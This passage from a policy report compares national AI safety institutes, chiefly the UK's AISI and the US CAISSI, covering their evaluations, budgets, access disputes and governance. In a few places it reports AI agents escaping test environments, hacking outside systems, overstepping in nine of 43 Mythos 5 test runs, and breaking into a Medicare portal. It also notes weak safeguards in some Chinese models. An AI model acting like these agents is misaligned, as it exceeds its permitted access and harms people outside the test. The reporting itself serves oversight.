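The only public information is therefore the executive order, which outlines the scheme and its purpose, and some general remarks by officials. The public doesn't know the threshold, which companies are taking part, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the terms on which the government handles a model. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, and neither Britain nor the European Union would comment. Britain has had a reason to care about the answer since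 September, when the White House asked for new models to be withheld from AISI.

Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend. If they were published, developers would know what to train for and attackers might get ideas, and the order makes the tests classified. These reasons don't apply to the procedure or the companies' names. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reports. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter seen by Semafor.

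In August, the non-profit Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. On 1 September it sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury to enforce the request, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

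### An evaluation in full: DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's most detailed public work concerns Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with publicly released weights, mainly to find out how far it lagged behind the best American models. It published the results on 1 May as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST).

The testers ran the model on servers they rented, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends. They first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check their setup, then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, are not public, so a developer could not easily have trained a model on the answers. The centre used Inspect, the British institute's toolkit, for tasks in which a model works as an agent.

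| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
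| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall rating comes from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

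p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, counting each of the five subjects equally. It then sets the scale so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

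Finally, the centre plotted the ratings of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates and fitted a trend line to each country's models. The Chinese line ran about eight months behind the American one. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks it reported, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The centre's table helps to explain the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests, all of which were public, but 16 and 17 points lower on the two non-public tests. Training on leaked answers might explain some of this, but so might the simpler fact that several of the public tests have become too easy to separate good models. The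 centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it is hard to accuse it of picking the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

The centre found DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The eight-month figure is less certain than it looks. The centre estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the challenges. It also limited each model to one million weighted tokens per hacking challenge, and a higher limit might have changed the scores. Khanna cites a gap of perhaps three to six months. The centre's next report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026), found gaps within that range. It rated the model, released in June, about as capable overall as one from December and about as good at hacking as one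 from February.

Khanna objects mainly to what the centre left out of its V4 Pro evaluation. The centre's first DeepSeek study, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST), published in September 2025, covered censorship as well as performance and security. The V4 Pro evaluation has no section on censorship or propaganda, although the AI Action Plan had called for one. It also doesn't test the model's safeguards, which would matter more to someone worried about misuse.

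The centre also has a conflict of interest, because its job includes promoting American AI and this gives it a reason to find that a Chinese competitor is behind. But it published its method, chose the benchmarks in advance and included a price comparison unflattering to American models, which makes the report more credible than the centre's aims would suggest. Other laboratories can download the same model and repeat most of the work.

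### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, amid a national security push, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026). Budd (2026), a Republican senator, objected in writing to two White House officials, arguing that open findings help researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He welcomed the NSA's new role but wanted the centre to keep working alongside it and to publish where possible.

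The halt cannot have been total, because the GLM-5.2 assessment published on 17 July tested safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but when working as an agent it refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on a browser component. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models. On 23 July the centre published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a study of another Chinese model conducted jointly with the British institute. According to Khanna, the testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

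Both reports concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The order may have applied only to American models, or officials may have relaxed it for a while. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. The centre still issues guidance, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a NIST draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone with a task.

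### Who does what in Washington

The executive order spread the government's work on frontier models across several departments. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

| Body | Who leads it | Its part |
|---|---|---|
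| CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Arvind Raman (acting) | Unclassified evaluations, agreements with developers, voluntary guidance |
| NSA, in the defence department | General Joshua Rudd | Decides which models the framework covers; helps to run the classified cyber tests |
| CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Answers to Secretary Markwayne Mullin | Defends civilian federal networks; helps to set up the tests and the framework |
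| Treasury | Scott Bessent | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps to design the framework |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House | Sean Cairncross | Advises on the framework and holds documents about it |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy, in the White House | Michael Kratsios | Advises on the framework |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | Presidential task force on AI |

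The NSA's specialists work in its Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the NSA to work with industry through that centre on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. In principle, the NSA handles classified tests and CAISSI handles unclassified ones, but both want early access to the same models from the same few companies. Only the NSA's director can decide that a model is covered.

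The role of the Super Intelligence Force is less clear. Brooks (2026), in *White House Super Intelligence Force Signals New AI Era*, presents it as a way to build the country's next technological advantage, which sounds more like industrial strategy than safety testing. In November, the White House confirmed to the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force, and said he had commissioned a report on AI's risks from a different group, his council of science and technology advisers.

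### The move to the White House

Around April 2026, the month Burns lost the directorship, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House to work under the two men. The Information revealed the plan, and *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) summarised its report. A White House official spoke of coordination problems, which are plausible given how many agencies now share the work.

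By 8 November the arrangement seemed looser. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre, which has only $10 million a year, more attention and perhaps more money.

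The critics have the stronger case so far. The White House had already removed one director and reportedly stopped the centre's reports before anyone moved offices. The budget has stayed at its 2024 level. Informal reporting will also make it hard for Congress to find out who was responsible if a finding is changed before publication.

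## Which is the better model for another country, the UK or the US institute?

For most countries the British institute is the better model, mainly because it has enough specialists to devise its own tests. The American centre's biggest advantage is that the leading developers are American companies, and another country can't gain that by copying the centre. But the British design has a serious weakness in its supply of new models, which the White House interrupted in September 2026 just by asking two companies to hold them back.

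| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Government decision, no statute | Department's decision, no statute of its own |
| Yearly money | About $80 million (estimate) | $10 million |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | Roughly a dozen staff in 2024, with departures since |
| Route to model access | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; research memorandum with Google DeepMind | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
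| What it publishes | Test results, research, software | Guidance; studies of Chinese models until a reported halt |
| Link to standards | Offers methods that standards bodies may adopt | Sits inside the national standards agency |
| Link to security agencies | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence laboratory | Shares the field with the NSA, which has the larger role |
| Exposure to political change | New name in 2025, new department in 2026 | Two new names and two lost directors since June 2025 |

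The British budget figure comes from ABC News's estimate that the American centre gets about one-eighth as much.

### What a founder gets from each design

The difference in staff matters most. A small team can do careful work with existing tests, as CAISI did when it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through mostly public benchmarks. Finding the limits of the strongest models takes new tests and a lot of computing power. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget evaluations can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A country with a budget like the US institute's would do better to test a few models thoroughly than to test every new release badly.

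AISI's place at the centre of government helps it get a fast response, as Andy Burnham's quick reaction to its directors' letter showed. The Straits Times reports that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote the letter.

Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting on AI and the workforce, the subject of its inquiry, had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date when members would be away. A country that puts its institute next to the head of government should probably also give it a written duty to answer to the legislature.

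The American centre, by contrast, belongs to a standards agency that outlasts changes of president and gives it a short path from a test method to a published standard. Most countries already have a standards body, so they could easily copy this part of the design.

Jurisdiction also matters. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI complied, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government then extended its control to the lists of outside organisations that get powerful cyber models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had drawn up those lists themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the lists would now need explicit government approval,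 although a White House official still described companies' participation as voluntary.

Officials in the White House and elsewhere in the Commerce Department hold this leverage, not CAISI, and they could use it even if the centre did not exist. If a country without frontier developers copied the American design, it would get a small testing office in a standards agency, but none of the pressure that makes American companies cooperate.

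### The dispute over British access

On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament that AISI was already receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This arrangement lasted less than eight more weeks.

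On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic offered the model only to some American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week, so it had not lost access to every American model.

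Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that the office had briefed both companies months earlier on the planned executive order on reviewing models.

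A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Trump had said more bluntly that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

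The security reason has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every extra copy outside the developer's control is a risk until someone has fixed those flaws. The claim of a settled policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless American reviewers had already finished with that model. The request was only for the United States to go first, but if a developer launches as soon as the American review ends, Britain has no time to test the model before release.

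Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case of a model AISI did not receive, and de Zoete acknowledged the lack of access. Kelly reports that Anthropic declined to submit a second model that month, evidently Opus 5.5, and that AISI would not get the new OpenAI models either. OpenAI declined to comment, so its part in the dispute is less certain.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Narayan had lobbied for this behind the scenes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. By 10 November AISI was again testing an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

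Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, AISI could not access Anthropic's newest models for almost six weeks. Leading developers now release models so often that AISI missed at least one important launch and probably several.

### A country with few frontier developers

Britain had little to withhold in return. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Butcher includes it among the developers whose unreleased models AISI regained access to after the reversal. If Washington can affect testing of a London-based developer, a country with no such developer has even less protection.

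Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. That would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to British customers. It might have given ministers some leverage over the models of 22 September, but British users would have had to wait for them. A smaller country would also risk developers skipping its market altogether.

Defenders of the British approach reply that scientific skill brings influence anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and that testers in several countries, including the United States, use its Inspect software. They also argue that AISI can act as an "honest broker" on technical questions because it comes from neither AI superpower.

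The best evidence for this reply comes from an AISI test that went wrong. In July 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations outside the test. AISI published a report on 4 August. Anthropic then investigated its own model and published the results on 23 October, the same day as a second AISI report. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had overstepped in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic publicly examined its model's conduct because a foreign government's testers had reported it. The dispute over access, which took place between the two AISI reports, did not stop that work.

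Still, influence over a developer is different from influence over the government that regulates it. AISI gives Anthropic experts who can find a flaw before criminals do, but the White House has the NSA and CAISI for that and does not need AISI. AISI's skill did not prevent the September request, and the only reported explanation for the reversal is a minister's lobbying. Its reputation may have strengthened Narayan's case, but a country with weaker scientists and a more distant relationship with Washington could have waited much longer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, which makes it easier to replace. It also cannot be much of an honest broker between the superpowers while one of them can cut off its access to models.

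An institute's skill counts for more with open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission. The American review process covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A country that gets good at testing open models can publish useful findings even when its relations with Washington are bad.

### Weaknesses that neither design solves

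Both institutes depend on developers' goodwill, but AISI depends on it more. An American company that refuses to cooperate with CAISI knows that the US government can restrict its exports, while a company that refuses to cooperate with AISI risks some bad publicity and pressure from a minister.

Testing time can also be very short. AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were enough only because the model succeeded in every run. A failure would have been much harder to interpret, since more time or a larger budget might have changed the result. The American executive order guarantees no minimum testing period. An access agreement could set one, and the founder of a new institute should ask for this before almost anything else.

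Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by building them. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed a chief technology officer who had led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director, however, had come from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

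This background hasn't made everyone deferential. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist on that list, later said that the AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, but he said so after leaving AISI, when he no longer needed the companies' cooperation. Many people blame Collin Burns's removal in the United States on his past at Anthropic. If they are right, a company background has caused the opposite problem there. The founder of a new institute can require staff to sit out tests of a former employer's models, but a small team may then have nobody left to run them.

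The UK government also has a financial tie to OpenAI and Anthropic, which will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory is part of a package that HM Treasury, the finance ministry, presented on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), less than two weeks after the access dispute ended. The sum is roughly three times AISI's estimated yearly budget. It doesn't buy a favourable test result, but it gives ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with the two companies whose models they most need to examine.

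Neither institute can act on what it finds, though CAISSI at least belongs to the department that restricted two Anthropic models in June. A country that wants its institute's test results to have consequences has to decide beforehand which official receives a bad result and what that official may do about it.

### What a middle-sized country could copy

The easiest things to copy are the UK's Inspect software, much of its evaluation code and its engineering playbook, which are all free. Another country could also publish its methods and tell developers about flaws before telling the public, as AISI does, at little cost. AISI's recruitment is harder to copy because early access to models and interesting work probably help it hire on lower pay. A country that cannot promise early access may have to pay more.

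A country founding an institute could copy the US link to a standards agency and place a British-style research team inside that agency, with its own budget and recruitment rules. The new institute should also have a statute that protects its director and its right to publish, which neither the UK nor the US institute has.

A team with a quarter of AISI's staff could not cover every danger. It would do better to specialise in skills the larger institutes lack, such as testing safeguards in the country's own language or understanding attacks on its type of power grid. Those skills would give developers and other governments a reason to want a smaller country's help.

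Much of the rest depends on national circumstances. Britain started first, has a large pool of AI researchers in London and can afford about $80 million a year. Its prime minister can get the heads of the main companies on the phone, and it has a minister who could persuade the White House to change its mind. The American centre's access depends on its government's power to keep a developer's product off the market. A middle-sized country should plan on testing closed models only once they are on sale, with the safeguards on, and treat any earlier access as a bonus that another government may withdraw.

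## What have other countries built, and how do they work together?

Most AI safety institutes outside Britain and the United States are small advisory bodies. Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea together set aside roughly $27 million to $34 million a year for theirs, well under half the estimated budget of the British AI Security Institute (AISI). These institutes do much the same work, but their hosts range from a ministry to a university. The European Union, by contrast, gave its AI Office the power to demand access to a model and fine the developer, and Australia now plans something similar.

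The table converts multi-year budgets into yearly ones, with rough US dollar equivalents at 2025 exchange rates.

| Institute | Start | Host | Money and staff | Main product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry ministry | A$7.5 million a year ($5 million) | Commissioned report on risks from AI agents |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry ministry, with a research institute | C$10 million a year ($7 million) | Funded research; advice on what testers should disclose |
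| Japan | February 2024 | Information technology agency | About 23 staff | Guides to safety testing |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Public electronics research institute | 10–20 billion won a year ($7–14 million); at least 30 staff | Research and joint tests |
| Singapore | 2022, as an AI safety institute since May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year ($8 million) | Methods for testing whole AI systems |
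| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with partner institutions | Up to 200 million rupees to start ($2 million) | Research projects at partner institutions |
| France (INESIA) | January 2025 | Four existing public bodies | Draws on its members' staff | Advice on testing with few resources |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Enforcement of the AI Act |
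| China (association) | February 2025 | Universities, laboratories and state think tanks | – | International dialogue |

Japan's staff count dates from 2024, and South Korea's figures are plans from before its institute opened. The Indian and European sums are initial funding, not yearly budgets.

### Australia: from adviser to examiner

Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit, and put it inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources with A$29.9 million over four years. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force. A ministry can set up an institute like this without a new law, and the staff work close to the officials who draft legislation. They also answer to a minister, who can change their focus as easily as the British and American governments changed that of their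 own institutes.

Australia's AI Safety Institute aims to test new models and applications, help regulators deal with emerging harms, and shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. It has some technical specialists of its own and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and with CSIRO, the national science agency. It has also signed memorandums of understanding with frontier developers. The National AI Centre, a separate body, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses. The institute's remit is wider than AISI's because it also monitors how AI affects families, communities and the economy.

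At first the institute was only supposed to advise. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing agencies would keep responsibility for AI harms in their own fields, such as privacy or consumer protection, and the institute would give them independent technical advice. The minister, Tim Ayres, sounded more ambitious in a founding statement from the department, which promised the institute the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The institute had no legal power to ensure compliance, though it could tell a regulator if it found a breach.

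The Australian government changed its mind within a year. In September 2026, OpenAI told it that one of the company's agents had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies could be penalised for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, but the government has not yet set the penalties. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

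This is a sensible division of labour. The institute would have legal backing for its requests for access, which AISI has never had, while a different body would decide on punishment. Engineers at a developer might still talk frankly to the testers, though they would know that a bad result could reach that body.

The plan's weak point is capacity. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, called on the government to set clear skill requirements for the people who test high-risk models. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive said. The institute's first publication came out only in August 2026, and the department had commissioned it from an outside body, the Gradient Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). AISI and a security firm took five months to build one test network.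 An institute with about A$7.5 million a year could run existing tests on new models, but it would need far more money to examine every frontier model in depth.

Albanese called Australia "a first mover in these areas". The European Union's powers over frontier developers had already been in force for three months.

### Canada's ministry and its outside researchers

Canada also placed its institute in a ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, but relies more on researchers outside government. It promised C$50 million in April 2024 and launched the institute that November. The institute's main partner is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research organisation that already funded many of the country's leading AI scientists. The ministry therefore doesn't have to compete for staff it could not afford, but academics may prefer interesting problems to those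 a minister urgently needs solved.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute calls itself CAISI, which was also the American centre's abbreviation from June 2025 to October 2026. In older documents, "CAISI" may refer to either one.

### Technical agencies in Japan and South Korea

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software, skills and cyber security. Its structure is elaborate for about 23 people, with a council and a steering committee overseeing a secretariat of six teams. Akiko Murakami, who came from IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo Japan, is the executive director.

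The committees make sense because the institute was set up to coordinate other people's work. It had said it would not do its own research and development, and in 2024 it published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and "red-team" them, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. Araujo and colleagues described this as light-touch development of standardised procedures. Such guides help companies test their own products, but the Japanese government can't use them to learn what a new American model can do.

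South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory in Seongnam, a technology centre just south of Seoul. Its researchers therefore have engineers and equipment nearby that a ministry would have to hire or buy. The government planned to spend between 10 and 20 billion won a year on the institute and to hire at least 30 people. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute, which gives it a firmer legal basis than either AISI or the American centre. A future minister could still cut its budget, but abolishing the provision would take a vote in the National Assembly.

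### A university in Singapore and a network of partners in India

Singapore's national AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre, which Nanyang Technological University has run since June 2022. The government gave the centre this role in May 2024. Its government partner is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital industries. A university can hire academics on terms they are used to and publish freely, and the partner agency can use the results in policy.

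It's unclear how much a new title changes an existing centre. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues thought there was too little information to tell whether Singapore's centre had really become similar to the British, American and Japanese institutes. The centre has since produced testing work that other institutes use, so more than its title has changed.

India has distributed the work most widely. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It follows a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a small central office sets the programme and universities, companies and other partners carry out the projects. In October 2024, the ministry had consulted Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Indian Institutes of Technology and the digital rights group Access Now. The resulting plan moved away from regulation and towards setting standards,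 identifying risks and detecting harm.

The institute is supposed to use Indian data and reflect the country's social and linguistic diversity. India has dozens of major languages, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil. The arrangement is also cheap, with initial funding of up to 200 million rupees. But testing whether a model can take over a company network requires one team that can build the network, run the model and interpret the result, which would be hard for several universities with separate grants to organise.

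### France's federation

France created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, shortly before hosting a global AI summit in Paris. INESIA brings together four existing public bodies: the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory, and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly.

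France therefore got specialists in hacking, mathematics and measurement on the first day without creating a new organisation. But they still belong to their original employers, which have other priorities. One of the two steering bodies exists to protect the state and the other to help business grow, so the joint leadership also builds in a disagreement that other countries have had between governments. Araujo and colleagues noticed this mixture in 2024, before INESIA existed. They wrote that France was giving innovation more weight than the first institutes did and might start a "second wave" of institutes that would appeal to developing countries.

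### The EU AI Office since August 2026

The EU AI Office, a regulator that also does the work of a safety institute, is part of the European Commission's technology department. Under the AI Act, it supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, these companies have had legal duties, such as documenting how they built a model. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks and protect it from theft.

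For the first year, the AI Office could ask questions and help companies understand the rules, but could not punish anyone who ignored it. That changed on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand documents and information. If these don't show whether a provider is complying, or if it has reason to suspect a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the provider's normal interface or by deeper technical means, including access to the source code.

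When an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also order the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

AISI has none of these powers. But even the Act does not require approval before release. A provider must notify the Commission when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, or when it becomes clear that it will, so officials may hear about a model during training. The provider does not have to wait for them to test it. A recall also does little about a model whose weights have been published.

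The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. On 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them in the autumn how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

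Some lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act covers a company whose model escapes during an experiment and damages someone else's computers, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the EU can punish a company for documenting a product badly but not for this kind of damage. The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act's rules on systemic risk require providers to address risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. But that duty might not cover a model the company never intends to release, and a court may have to decide.

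The AI Office is less short of money than the small institutes, but it has far more to do, including overseeing other parts of the AI Act and promoting the use of AI in Europe. Officials who want to restrict a model will need evidence that survives a challenge from the developer's lawyers. A report with a known setup error is still a useful warning for AISI, but in a legal case the developer would attack that error first.

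### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association introduced itself internationally in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The government supports it, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, studied the association in 2025 and found that its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety.

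The Chinese AI Safety Network, an earlier group with a similar name, was even less clearly defined. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and no website in Chinese. They could not tell whether the projects it listed were its own or work its members would have done anyway. The association has better-connected members and a clearer role.

China has divided the usual jobs of an AI safety institute among several organisations and given the association the diplomatic one, as a point of contact for foreigners. Several of the association's members also test models and write technical standards, so together they have much of an institute's expertise. The association has no evident mandate to test Chinese models before release. Chinese regulators do not depend on it for authority, because they already have legal powers over AI services offered to the public. State agencies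 are also responsible for the national emergency plan, which mentions AI.

### The international network

The ten members of the international network of institutes are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. Kenya is the only African member and had announced few details of an institute when it joined.

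At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a new focus on the science of testing. The new name also suited the American centre, which had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier. Australia had announced a new "AI Safety Institute" only about two weeks before the meeting.

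Britain became the Network Coordinator at the same meeting. In this role, AISI organises shared work and helps partners develop better tests, but it has no authority over the other members. The network has no power of its own either, so a member that ignores an agreed practice faces no formal penalty.

The members mostly share methods, but they also run joint testing exercises. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), they held technical workshops with researchers and companies in San Diego at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, to find out where they agreed about evaluation. The workshops produced a list of practices and unanswered questions about automated tests, which the US standards agency NIST released as *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, where they compared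 evaluation tools and discussed how to test AI agents. By then they had finished their first guidance document, which is for outside organisations that test AI, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

This is useful to a small institute, which can learn in a few days what took AISI years of trial and error. But it does not give the institute a model to test. The September 2026 dispute over British access was between the network's coordinator and one of its founding members, and ministers settled it directly with Washington. The network also has not set up a public system for warning members about a dangerous model or an escaped agent, although the 2024 statement that led to its creation raised the possibility of sharing information about incidents.

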